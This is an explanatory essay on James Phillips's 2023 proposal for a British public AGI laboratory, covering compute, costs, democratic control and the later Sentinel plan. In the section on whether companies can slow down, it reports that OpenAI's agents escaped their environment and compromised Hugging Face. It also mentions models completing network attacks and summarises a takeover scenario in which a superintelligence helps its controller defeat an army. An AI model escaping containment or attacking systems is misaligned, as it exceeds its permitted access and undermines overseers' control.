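# James Phillips's 2023 proposal for a British public AGI laboratory

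## The paper, its authors and Britain's position in AI in early 2023

James W. Phillips, a neuroscientist and former science adviser in 10 Downing Street, published the policy paper "Securing Liberal Democratic Control of AGI through UK Leadership" with co-authors on his Substack newsletter in March 2023. He and his co-authors urged the British state to buy AI supercomputers comparable to those of the leading American companies and to grow an elite public laboratory for frontier AI research. They also called for an advisory group, drawn from frontier technology rather than the established universities, to pick the large projects that would run on the machines.

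Jack Clark summarised the paper in *Import AI 321*, the 21 March 2023 issue of his newsletter, and the account of the paper's contents here follows his summary. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, found the recommendations sensible and thought almost any country could adopt them. He quotes only Phillips and does not name the co-authors.

Phillips defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI "capable of performing most cognitive labour a human can do", and thought that someone might build it within the decade. His definition covers any system that can do this work, whether or not it thinks as people do. Nobody had such a system in 2023. Companies had frontier AI, the usual name for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The main example in March 2023 was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in the middle of that month.

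Training and running a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for images that also suit the arithmetic of modern AI. A country has sovereign capability in a technology when it can build or run it without the permission of another state or a foreign company. In early 2023 Britain had very little sovereign capability in frontier AI, although one of the world's best AI laboratories was in London.

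### From neuroscience to Downing Street

Phillips described his time in government in *How to Build the British ARPA*, an interview he gave to Statecraft after leaving. During his PhD he had become interested in how institutions organise and fund scientists. He knew Dominic Cummings slightly, through a network of people who studied Bell Labs and the early ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. In January 2020 Cummings, by then chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, published his call for "weirdos and misfits" to work in government. Phillips arrived at No. 10 on 15 April 2020, during the first Covid lockdown and a few months after finishing his doctorate. He had never had an office job. He joined the Policy Unit, the prime minister's small group of policy advisers, and believes he was its first lead on science and technology.

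Phillips's first big fight was over Covid tests. British rules allowed only tests at least as sensitive as the laboratory PCR test. Phillips and the researchers he had telephoned argued that speed and scale mattered as much, because a test that catches half of infections does far more good across a whole population than a 99% sensitive test does on one person. By his account, officials took from April to July 2020 to accept this, and agreed only after he had written a 20-page argument and Cummings had called the senior scientists to a meeting. The home lateral flow tests resulted from that decision. Phillips concluded that senior officials without technical knowledge could neither judge the argument nor see whom to hire, and that an unorthodox project needs a team recruited for the purpose. The officials he calls blockers would presumably give a different account.

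Phillips also helped to create the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder with unusual freedom from government rules. The 2019 Conservative manifesto had promised £800 million for a high-risk, high-reward research agency, and Phillips acknowledges that the idea of a British ARPA was decades old by then. His group contributed to the design by choosing to appoint exceptional leaders first and let them settle the programmes, hiring and procurement afterwards. A normal government body starts with a detailed business case and appoints someone to run it only at the end. The 2023 paper likewise proposed starting with a leader with technical and entrepreneurial skill, who would then build the laboratory's research agenda.

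His interest in AI dates from the same years. In *Mind games*, a Spectator article from October 2023, Phillips (2023) recalled that his team at No. 10 often spoke with researchers at AI companies, who believed they were much closer to superintelligent systems than the public discussion suggested. Some of them were frightened. He wrote this seven months after the paper, when AI safety was already high on the political agenda, but it explains why a neuroscientist with a background in research funding took up AGI.

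### One company in London

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million, as the technology news site Verdict recounts. Under Google's ownership it built AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The sale drew little attention in Westminster. Matt Davies, in *A Lost Decade?*, a history of British AI policy for the AI Now Institute, found only one mention of DeepMind in Parliament's official record in 2014, in a House of Lords debate on research spending months after the deal. He also notes that DeepMind gave access to compute as a reason for selling. In 2018 the investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the government's AI taskforce, asked in an essay whether ministers should have blocked the sale and whether they might still buy the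 company back.

In the same month as the AGI paper, Phillips and Paul Nightingale of the University of Sussex published a measurement of how far Britain relied on DeepMind. They were challenging a statistic that British ministers often cited, that the country produces 13% of the world's most-cited 1% of research papers. According to Times Higher Education's *UK science ‘smashed‘ by US and China in priority areas* (2023), they objected that this top 1% comes to about 18,000 papers a year, while in some subjects perhaps a dozen significantly advance the field. They instead took the 100 most-cited AI papers for 2020, 2021 and 2022 and counted where the authors worked. Nearly 8% were in Britain, against 71% in the United States and 11% in China. Without DeepMind's papers, the British share fell to 1.9%, behind France (4.9%) and Germany (4.2%) and close to Australia and Switzerland. Only one British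 university was among the top 100 institutions on this measure, compared with four from Canada.

Verdict gives the exact figures as 7.84% and 1.86%. Davies gives 7.2% for the first, but this looks like a slip, because he cites a Financial Times column by Anjana Ahuja, and the repost of that column, Today in the Markets' *World-leading?*, has 7.8%. With either figure, roughly three quarters of Britain's share came from one American-owned company.

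The study warrants some caution because Nightingale and Phillips, by then an honorary senior research fellow at University College London, had put it online without peer review, and because counting authors gives extra weight to laboratories that publish in large teams, as DeepMind does. Verdict reports a separate count by the search company Zeta Alpha, which avoids the second problem by counting papers. In that count, Britain contributed to 16 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022, and DeepMind wrote 11 of those. The remaining five are a larger share than the study's 1.9%, but still a small one.

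A reader of Times Higher Education complained beneath the article that the study dropped DeepMind "for no apparent reason". For most purposes the complaint is fair, because DeepMind's researchers lived in London, paid British taxes and trained people who might go on to other British firms. The comparison with France and Germany may also favour those countries if it included their American-owned laboratories. But leaving DeepMind out makes sense if the question is what Britain could direct, or keep if the owner changed its plans, and that was the question behind the AGI paper. Nightingale called the company a "single point of failure". Richard Jones, a professor of innovation policy at Manchester, welcomed the study as a corrective but thought it undervalued the breadth of British research, since a country can benefit from things it did not invent.

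How strong Britain appears in AI research still depends on the measure used. Times Higher Education's *Collaborate globally to retain strength in AI research, UK urged* (2026) reports figures from the publisher Elsevier in which 26.7% of British AI papers rank among the world's most-cited tenth, against a global average of 18.2%. That is a good result, but on the sort of broad measure that Nightingale and Phillips distrusted.

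### Fewer than a thousand GPUs

Britain had about 1.4% of the compute in the Top500, a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers that their owners have entered for a standard benchmark. People who wrote about British AI in 2023 often described this as its share of the world's compute. Davies gives the figure, with a rank of tenth in the world, down from third in 2005. The UK government (2021) reported it as a share of the Top500 in a report on large-scale computing, and the government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), which an expert panel delivered in March of that year, put the share at 1.3% for November 2022. The list leaves out much of what technology companies run in their own data centres, so it does not show Britain's share of all the computing in the world, which neither report gives.

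The Top500 is also a poor guide to AI capacity. Its benchmark measures the high-precision arithmetic that climate models need, whereas AI training can use lower-precision arithmetic on specialised chips such as GPUs. Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, scores 175 petaflops on the benchmark (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), yet the review lists its "AI performance" as 10 exaflops, more than fifty times as much. ARCHER2, the most powerful public machine in Britain, ranked 28th and ran on ordinary processors. Counting GPUs is cruder but more relevant to AI. The review found 984 Nvidia A100s, then the standard chip for AI work, at three British sites where public researchers could use them, and compared that number with systems elsewhere.

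| Who had the GPUs | Number |
|---|---|
| British public researchers, early 2023 | 984 |
| Perlmutter, a public system in the United States | 6,000 |
| OpenAI, on Microsoft's cloud in 2020 | 10,000 |
| Leonardo, a public system in Italy | 14,000 |
| Meta, in 2022 | 21,400 |

The public systems on this list are shared among many sciences, as the British ones were, whereas the companies used theirs only for AI.

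Phillips based his most striking comparison on the same count. Clark quotes him as saying that GPT-4 and its successors needed tens of thousands of top GPUs for months, so that one private laboratory in California was using at least 25 times the compute available through the entire British state to train a single model. The British figure is sound, though it covers only chips open to researchers and leaves out the Met Office and the nuclear weapons establishment, which run their own machines. The American figure was an estimate, because OpenAI had declined to publish how much compute GPT-4 took, citing competition and safety. Phillips's point would largely stand even if the ratio were off by a factor of two in either direction, because a public sector with 984 GPUs could not have trained a model of that class in any useful time.

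### Plans already on the table

The AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the government, had raised the problem with ministers before Phillips did. In December 2022 it drafted a memo on large language models, the kind of AI that learns from huge amounts of text and produces new text in reply. The memo, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), called for "national and sovereign capability" in the technology and warned that inaction would give overseas companies control of it. The council argued that hostile states could use the models for disinformation or to find flaws in software, and that a country without its own would be badly placed to respond. Public services could also use them to answer citizens' questions or help doctors sort through records. The council thought open-source models would not meet this need because they would develop much more slowly than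 the best private ones.

The council also argued in its memo that language models need a critical mass of money and expertise in one place, whereas other AI methods do well when capability is spread around. British start-ups lacked the long-term capital of their American rivals, and academics lacked the compute. This argument points towards a single large laboratory, but the council stopped well short of proposing a state one, and the memo does not mention AGI. The council wanted the government to buy from British-owned firms, form partnerships and work through the universities, ARIA and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science. Its formal recommendation was to examine the options and draw up a plan.

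The Turing Institute had its own scheme, the Turing Foundation Model, which the UK government review describes as a sovereign AI resource for the public sector. Researchers would build large language models with government and industry and train hundreds of PhD students.

The review was the most concrete of these plans. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who was also a vice president of research at Google, DeepMind's owner, chaired it. The panel asked for an AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 top-specification chips by the summer of 2023, and for an exascale supercomputer, one that performs at least a billion billion calculations a second, by 2026. It argued on political as well as scientific grounds, saying that without more compute Britain lacked the means to steer frontier AI in line with its own values. The government announced £900 million for exascale and AI computing alongside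 the review, according to *The UK's Future of Compute Review is published*, a page from the industry trade association techUK.

Three thousand chips would have more than tripled what British researchers had. The panel compared the number with academic projects such as BLOOM, a language model that French researchers had trained on 384 A100s over four months, and by that standard it was generous. It was also about an eighth of the roughly 25,000 that Phillips's comparison implies for GPT-4. The panel knew of the gap, since it cited Anthropic's suggestion that the American public sector would need around 100,000 top GPUs to compete with private laboratories. But it was planning a shared facility, with time on the machines for any British AI researcher and regular calls for larger projects from universities and companies. Phillips wanted the state to match the American laboratories' machines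 and to employ people who would use them to build frontier AI.

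## Why the authors wanted AGI under democratic control

Almost everyone who studied British computing in early 2023 wanted more of it, so Phillips and his co-authors hardly had to defend the supercomputers. They did have to argue that the state should build frontier AI itself. Their argument was roughly that AGI may come soon and bring great power. They held that whoever builds it shapes how people use it, and that the companies now building it have no mandate from voters and are kept from slowing down by competition. They also held that a state cannot govern AI without the ability to build it, and concluded that a democracy should build AGI. The first premise and the conclusion are in the passages that Clark quotes and lists from the paper. Phillips made the points about competition and expertise most plainly in the press later in 2023.

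### Soon, powerful and in private hands

Phillips thought AGI was possible within the decade. He warned in the paper that "agentic" systems, which act on their own in pursuit of goals, might threaten Britain's existence, and he called the current path of development "inherently unsafe". By October, in the Spectator, he was taking his dates from the heads of AI companies. Demis Hassabis expected some form of human-equivalent intelligence in the next decade, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected to reach superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence, by 2030 or 2031. Phillips granted that they could be wrong, but did not mention that both run companies that gain from such forecasts.

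The forecast has still held up well. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, with major gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people across most economically valuable work. Phillips's definition is less demanding because it does not require a system to outperform people.

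His evidence of danger was more mixed. He cited an AI that took a few hours to rediscover banned chemical weapons and propose 40,000 candidate toxins. But that AI was a small drug-discovery model that its makers had used to design poisons as a demonstration, and having a frontier laboratory would not make a state any safer from it. He had stronger evidence in the Senate testimony of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said language models could already help with key steps towards a biological attack.

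Clark took the second step, that builders shape use, further than the passages he quotes. He called GPT-4 "hard power politics rendered via computation". One company held its weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, and let outsiders use the model only through an online service with controls. Such a company decides what the model refuses to do and who may use it. Clark compared GPT-4 to an oil refinery at the start of the oil age and expected a similar political backlash. He wrote that when forces outside government acquire hard power, the result is either a messy revolution or a wild overreaction by the state. That seems too gloomy, since many countries brought railways and electricity under law without either. As a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark was warning about the power of companies like his own, but a company that sells AI can also gain when people think of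 AI as power.

The same issue of his newsletter contains evidence that builders can lose some control over their models. Researchers at Stanford took LLaMA, a language model whose weights had leaked from Meta, and trained it further on answers from one of OpenAI's models, for about $600. In a blind comparison, their model, Alpaca, won 90 times and OpenAI's won 89. Alpaca imitated an older model and depended on both Meta's expensive training and OpenAI's answers, so the companies at the frontier kept their lead. But the episode suggests that a builder's control over how a model is used weakens as the model ages, and a public laboratory would have the same problem.

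On its own, the lack of a mandate is the weakest reason for public control, since nobody elects newspaper owners or drug companies either. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley finds one way of calling AI undemocratic ominous. He distinguishes a pluralist democracy, which gives people with very different beliefs control and veto points over how they are governed, from a homogenising one, which draws everybody into a single vision of the good life. On the pluralist view, private institutions that the majority does not run are part of what makes a country free. Phillips and Clark therefore need another reason. Clark adds the scale of the power, and Phillips adds the danger and the claim that the companies cannot stop.

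### Whether companies can slow down

Phillips wrote in the Spectator that people who know the risks are nonetheless "locked in a race against each other". The heads of all the major laboratories had signed a letter that year treating AI as an extinction risk comparable to nuclear war, but they had not slowed down. Every company might prefer that they all slow down, but each fears becoming irrelevant if it slows alone, which would also do little to reduce the overall danger. Phillips did not think the companies' own safety tests changed this, because they test a model only after building it and choose their own testing partners.

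Two pauses at OpenAI have since tested the claim. In August 2026, Axios reports, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pauses show that a leading company can stop, but each lasted two weeks or less and followed an accident, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between them.

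At about the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Clark has also reported on a statement in which about 1,337 employees asked the United States to help them pace AI progress.

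If OpenAI's leaders could slow down alone for long, they would not need their rivals' agreement or Washington's help. The events of 2026 therefore fit a weaker version of Phillips's claim, that a company can halt for days after an accident but does not expect to hold back for long while others continue. OpenAI's leaders may also want shared limits because these would favour whoever is ahead when they start. The events give less support to Phillips's remedy, because OpenAI's leaders asked for an arrangement that covers every laboratory, and a new public competitor would not supply one.

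### Whether a state must build AI to govern it

The argument depends most on the fourth step, because without it the state could regulate AI instead of building it. Phillips told the Guardian in May 2023 that understanding the technology requires people who have built it. That claim is about staff, and the 2023 paper draws a much stronger conclusion, that the state should build frontier AI itself.

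Phillips's Covid story is better evidence that government needs staff who can recognise good advice than that it needs its own laboratory. He could judge the argument for rapid testing although he had never developed a test. He told Statecraft that he had spent about ten days phoning people in Britain and America and asking each for five others who thought differently. Whitehall could have hired such people without owning a test factory. The Vaccine Taskforce, on which ministers modelled their AI taskforce in 2023, bought its vaccines from companies.

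The state's AI Security Institute is another counterexample, since it learns a good deal about frontier models that others build. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute found models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need 20 hours.

Probably the best argument for a public laboratory is that people who train models learn which choices in the data and the training produce dangerous behaviour, while they can still change them. Testers usually see a model only after it has been built, and they depend on the company for access. Builders' knowledge goes out of date quickly, so a government that hired former builders and gave them nothing to build would have to keep replacing them. The laboratory would have to train serious models, though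 they may not have to be as large as those of the leading American companies.

Even if all four steps hold, a democracy that builds AGI controls only the AGI it builds, and Phillips mostly feared AGI built by others.

### What "control" can mean

Democratic control can take several forms. The state may own the laboratory and its machines. Ministers may be able to tell the laboratory what to build and when to stop. Parliament may be able to question the people in charge, demand documents and refuse funding. Or private companies may own everything and work under rules that a regulator enforces. Consulting the public does not put a company under democratic control, because the company chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers.

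| | Public ownership | Direction by ministers | Accountability to parliament | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind in London, under Google | No | No | MPs can invite its managers to give evidence | General law, with no special rules for building models |
| A British state laboratory using American chips | Yes, though new chips depend on Washington | As much as its founding law allows | Yes, through its budget and the responsible minister | The state would be regulating itself |
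| A private laboratory under a British licence | No | Only through the terms of the licence | Through the regulator | Yes, for work or sales in Britain |

Britain neither owns nor directs DeepMind, which influences the British government at least as much as the government influences it. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Hassabis briefed Rishi Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, and later described AI to Keir Starmer's cabinet as a solution for government rather than a problem. Ministers may ignore such advice, but they cannot tell Google what DeepMind should train. Parliament could pass a law on what the company does in London, but British governments have regulated the uses of AI and not its development. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, told Fortune (2026) that Britain is "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models". She must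 be counting DeepMind as American, which is reasonable if a company's nationality depends on who owns it.

The state laboratory passes that test, but it would depend on American suppliers. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes Britain's dependence on American technology as extremely deep, and notes the expectation that a close relationship with Washington guarantees access to the frontier. If that relationship soured, chips already in a British data centre would keep working. But a frontier laboratory has to keep buying new ones, and the American government can restrict their export. It would therefore have a say in how long the laboratory stayed at the frontier, even though British ministers could decide what the laboratory did with its machines.

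It is also unclear how much ministers would decide, since the 2023 paper left the research agenda to the laboratory's leader and the choice of major projects to the advisory group. Freedom like ARIA's may well make a laboratory better, but it also gives elected politicians less control over it.

Public ownership evidently does not guarantee distance from AI companies. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to ministers with concerns about Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA and a former AI adviser to the prime minister. He had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that spends much of its money on research involving AI. Public ownership does, however, give MPs a minister to question. In the same letter, the committee asked whether frontier companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after a recent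 incident. MPs can ask a minister about those commitments too, but the minister can do little to enforce them while they are voluntary.

A licence would change that. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie made the case for one to Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026. Ritchie argues that some harms come from the models themselves, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control, and that only developers can reduce them. The remedies he lists range from better safeguards to preventing companies from building some models. A British licence could impose these on a laboratory in London. Britain could refuse a laboratory in California access to its market, but that is a weaker threat and would not help against a model that escapes.

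Phillips distrusted regulation that relied on companies' goodwill and feared that they would end up "marking their own homework". Yet most of what he asked for in October 2023 was regulation. He wanted an audit of the risks before companies released the next generation of models, an independent body to appraise them, and physical security around advanced models, including "kill switches". He also suggested a cap on the computing power used in training. A public laboratory gives a government the most control over its own models but none over the private ones that Phillips feared, which licensing can cover. His worry about a race is therefore a better argument for licensing, ideally in several countries at once, with a laboratory to supply the regulator with staff who understand the models.

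### The case against another laboratory

A public laboratory that matched the leading American ones would also add another competitor to the race to build AGI. Merging the existing companies would avoid this problem. In 2023, Ian Hogarth called for turning them into an organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory. The 2023 paper would have left the companies in place and added a public laboratory.

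Phillips seems to have changed his view on this point within months. The June 2023 report on AI by Tony Blair and William Hague, of which he was a lead author, proposed a laboratory that would study the frontier but advance it only if safety also improved. In the Spectator he favoured an international laboratory to replace development by a single company. These are sensible replies, but they are also a large concession, because a laboratory that deliberately stays behind the frontier gives Britain less of the power that the 2023 paper was meant to secure.

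A state can in principle stop work on AGI more easily than a company, since it has no investors to lose. But it has rivals, and ministers who had spent billions would want something to show for it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the leaders of an American government project keep the option of abandoning the goal of building AGI quickly, if they see compelling evidence that they cannot do it safely. They would need procedures for an emergency pause and plans for high-stakes diplomacy with adversaries. A British laboratory would need the same, though stopping would be easier in one respect, because Britain was never likely to lead the race.

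Others worry about what a government would do if it succeeded. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, opens with a scenario in which DARPA, as ARPA is now called, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the training programme decides to seize power. The AI could defeat an army sent by the president to capture the data centres, and the agency could refuse an order from Congress to give up control. Elections and courts would survive only as long as the person in charge of the AI allowed them to. A commenter replied that seizing power is not in DARPA's culture, that it would probably hand control to the government, and that no such project operates in isolation.

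The comment is plausible about DARPA, but it relies on officials having good character, and constitutions exist so that people don't have to rely on that. The danger depends largely on how big a lead the AI gives its owner. If several countries and companies have similar systems, a British laboratory is one powerful institution among others, and the usual checks might work. A less dramatic danger would remain even then, because a government with capable AI could watch its citizens far more closely and would need fewer officials who might refuse an order.

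Forethought's *AGI and World Government* takes seriously the larger lead that a government project could gain, but still favours such a project. If AI progress accelerates enough, the first project to build AGI determines what happens next, and may share power or keep it. Forethought therefore wants a group of democracies to run that project, so that no single government makes that choice. Phillips's international laboratory is a similar proposal. It protects against a coup better than a purely British laboratory would, but gives British voters less control.

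The philosopher Nick Bostrom would keep development private. In his model of "open global investment", companies build AGI under government oversight and people worldwide can buy shares in them. Ownership would spread well beyond one country, and the builders would still be bound by familiar property and contract law. Governments could regulate these companies more closely than ordinary ones and offer them contracts or prizes for useful work. The risk that insiders would corrupt such a company is a reason to prefer a ministry only if there is reason to think the same people would behave better there.

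Bostrom's model is a fair challenge to Phillips, but it is more convincing as a way to share the gains from AGI than as a way to share decisions about it. Shares, unlike votes, are distributed according to wealth. A British pensioner with a few Google shares already owns a small part of DeepMind but has no say in what it trains. Wider ownership wouldn't slow the race to build AGI either, since small investors want a return as much as large ones do.

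The most radical objection is that nobody should build superintelligence yet, whoever owns the laboratory. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, defends a call to prohibit its development until there is widespread public consent and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 other prominent figures signed the call. Some people inside AI companies share the underlying fear. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that his company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, although he thought the risk from current models was low. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports his remarks and a call by Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the prime minister, for a multinational treaty on the development of superintelligence.

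Phillips wrote in the Spectator of "when (rather than 'if')" superintelligence arrives, which leaves little room for a ban. But he also said the world needed a consensus on how much risk to accept and who should decide. A ban that lasts until the public consents is one way to settle both questions. It is arguably more democratic than a laboratory, because it lets voters decide whether to have the technology at all. It works only if the main powers accept it and can check on one another, which would take the sort of technical staff that Phillips wanted the state to hire. The two positions are more compatible than they first appear. Berger, for example, leads a campaign, backed by more than 125 British lawmakers, to have superintelligence recognised as a threat to national and global security, and she also complained to Fortune that Britain is "being left behind" in AI development.

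## The proposed laboratory, its cost and whether Britain could build it

In March 2023, Phillips and his co-authors wanted the state to buy a supercomputer large enough for about one model like GPT-4 at a time. Whoever allocated the machine would in practice have decided what the laboratory built, and both the laboratory's leader and the advisory group had some claim to that decision. Clark's summary gives no budget or headcount and doesn't mention security or partners. Three months later, Phillips addressed most of these points, but by then he had also changed the laboratory's purpose.

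### Sentinel

*A New National Purpose*, the Blair-Hague report (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), proposed a national laboratory with the placeholder name Sentinel. Its staff would "test, understand and control" advanced AI, most of it built by companies. They would look for ways to interpret and contain the most capable models, and keep some of their tests secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. They would also warn the participating governments when superintelligent capabilities seemed likely within two years, and help coordinate a slowdown.

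In March Phillips had wanted a laboratory that built frontier AI. Sentinel would mainly test it, and would advance it only alongside "safety improvements", but this exception could still have led the laboratory to build frontier AI. Macon-Cooney and colleagues feared that companies were concentrating too much on large language models, and wanted the state to fund algorithms that people could interpret and control and that might offer similar capabilities if scaled up. Sentinel could only have found out whether such an algorithm worked by scaling it up, and if it had worked, the state would have owned a new frontier system.

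Phillips and his co-authors wanted Sentinel to become the "brain" of a British regulator and later of an international one. They thought AI was changing too fast for anyone to write rules first and do the research afterwards. They compared the laboratory loosely to CERN, and the regulator to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Companies might start by pledging to hand over their models' code and other details, and a law might later require it. Participating governments could also refuse to buy models above a certain capability unless Sentinel had evaluated them. This seems the most practical idea, because each government can decide for itself what to buy, though a company with mostly private customers could ignore it.

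Macon-Cooney and colleagues set four conditions and thought the laboratory would probably fail if the government broke any of them. It needed enough money to work at the cutting edge, freedoms like ARIA's, and a technical expert in charge, such as the head of a company's frontier laboratory. It also needed tight information security, to stop dangerous models leaking to hostile actors and to contain dangerous systems.

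These conditions suit a research laboratory better than a regulator's adviser. Parliament had exempted ARIA from ordinary procurement rules and freedom-of-information requests, which is tolerable for a body that funds high-risk research. If Sentinel's findings could keep a company's model out of government, the company and the public would want to see the reasons. A leader hired from a frontier company would also be judging former colleagues or rivals, although one purpose of public research was to give ministers advice free of such conflicts.

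Security would have been hard too, because Sentinel might have held code from several companies, making it a better target for spies than any one of them. Yet the proposal would also have opened it to foreign collaborators and to visitors from bodies such as the OECD. Weapons laboratories handle a similar problem by limiting what each person can see, but that slows the work.

### The Turing Institute's reply

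Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted to wind down the Alan Turing Institute's work on AI and redirect the money to Sentinel. They wrote that the institute had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge", and that its latest AI strategy made little or no mention of AGI or large language models. They argued that lack of money did not fully excuse this, because EleutherAI, a group that builds open-source models, and Mila, a Montreal institute led by Yoshua Bengio, had done well on relatively low budgets. One of the report's authors had worked with the company Zeta Alpha on an analysis that ranked Mila 22nd in the world for highly cited AI papers.

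Sir Adrian Smith, the Turing's director, called the criticism "ill-informed", according to Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory*. He complained that the Tony Blair Institute, the think tank behind the report, had not sought a wide range of opinions. He said the Turing's role was to apply data science and AI to national and global challenges and to bring experts together, and he asked the government for significant investment in AI research.

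Smith's complaint about the consultation was fair at least as far as his own institute was concerned. The report's acknowledgements list 18 people, of whom three worked at DeepMind and none is listed as a member of the Turing. The consultation did extend beyond industry, since the list also includes several academics and three people from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Smith's defence against the main charge is weaker, because applying AI is a different job from advancing it. The Turing could have done its own job well and still left Britain without a frontier laboratory. That possibility supports creating Sentinel, but it hardly justifies closing the Turing's AI work.

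The example of Mila is also hard to reconcile with the authors' argument that it was "better not to fund something at all" than to fund it too little to matter globally. If a modest public institute can do first-rate research, a modest Sentinel would have been worth having. The two claims are consistent only if the funding minimum applies just to laboratories that train frontier models, which Sentinel had largely given up doing.

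### What it would have cost in 2023

The proposal did not set a budget for Sentinel, but used DeepMind's spending as a guide. DeepMind had spent about £1 billion a year, mostly on salaries and computing, before Google merged it with its other main AI laboratory in 2023.

The price of the chips can be estimated from a proposal Anthropic made for the United States. *AI and the Future of Britain*, from Air Street Press, reports that Anthropic suggested the country invest $4 billion over three years in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, or $40,000 per GPU. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2024) puts the retail price of an H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100, at about $30,000. That leaves $10,000 per chip for networking, buildings and power, which is plausible but not generous.

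Macon-Cooney and colleagues asked for 30,000 such chips, ten times as many as the government planned, because they thought OpenAI had used about that many to train one model. At Anthropic's rate the chips would have cost $1.2 billion, or roughly £950 million, slightly more than the government's whole compute plan of £900 million. They wanted the chips for the shared AI Research Resource, so Sentinel would have needed a large share of them or additional chips of its own.

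Others were proposing public spending on AI at about the same time. Labour for the Long Term, a group in the Labour Party, proposed £11 billion for a national cloud and a British language model called BritGPT. Clark told Congress that Bengio wanted Canada to spend a billion Canadian dollars on its own large AI system.

| Proposal or budget | Sum | Approximate sum in pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio's system for Canada | C$1 billion | £600 million |
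| The British government's 2023 compute plan | £900 million | £900 million |
| 30,000 accelerators at Anthropic's rate | $1.2 billion over three years | £950 million |
| DeepMind before the merger | £1 billion a year | £1 billion a year |
| Anthropic's suggestion for the United States | $4 billion over three years | £3.2 billion |
| BritGPT and a national cloud | £11 billion | £11 billion |

The BritGPT figure is not directly comparable, because a national cloud would serve many users besides the people training the model. The other figures suggest that £1 billion a year would have paid for a serious laboratory in 2023. Owning 30,000 chips would have cost the laboratory about £315 million a year, leaving nearly £700 million for staff and everything else.

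The authors estimated that the government was spending £200 million to £300 million a year on AI, just over 1% of its research budget. A laboratory on DeepMind's scale would have cost at least three times as much, though still only about a twentieth of the research budget. The authors admitted that the money would have to come from other commitments. They asked for resources on the scale of HS2, the high-speed railway, to fund both AI and the rest of their science programme. Sentinel alone would have cost far less.

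The harder problem was the rising price of staying at the frontier. Clark estimated that training a frontier model cost $1 million to $5 million in 2020 and $50 million to $100 million in 2022 and 2023. Macon-Cooney and colleagues put the cost of models like OpenAI's in the "hundreds of millions", which looks too high for that date. Clark thought a $1 billion model was possible from late 2025.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues projected the trend further. If the compute behind the largest models doubled every six months, it would grow about a million times in a decade. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same model would become 32 times cheaper to train over that time. A frontier model would therefore cost about 33,000 times as much after ten years. A $100 million model would become a $3 trillion one, roughly what Britain produces in a year. They did not expect such growth to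 continue in full, and it can't. But even much slower growth would have left a laboratory on a fixed budget further behind every year, although it could have reproduced the previous generation of models ever more cheaply.

### Whether the same money would be enough in 2026

The largest companies' investments have since far exceeded the 2023 sums. Anthropic alone has announced $50 billion of investment in American AI infrastructure, about 40 times the price of the 30,000 chips. Quartz (2026) reports that it also arranged to use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts of power. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI ranked another site, Colossus 2, as the largest AI data centre in operation, with 946 megawatts. If 30,000 GPUs each used as much power as those in Colossus 1, they would need about 41 megawatts, or 4% of Colossus 2's capacity.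 A laboratory on £1 billion a year could not meet the March paper's goal of matching the leading American companies' machines.

It might still be able to train a good model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They included some that advanced the frontier. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training, and they might get 40% of that in practice. For 30,000 of them, the time needed is

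10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 8.3 million seconds,

or a little over three months. Britain's public AI supercomputer in Bristol, Isambard-AI, has 5,280 GPUs of the same generation, according to Computer Weekly. By the same arithmetic it would need about a year and a half, with no time left for anyone else.

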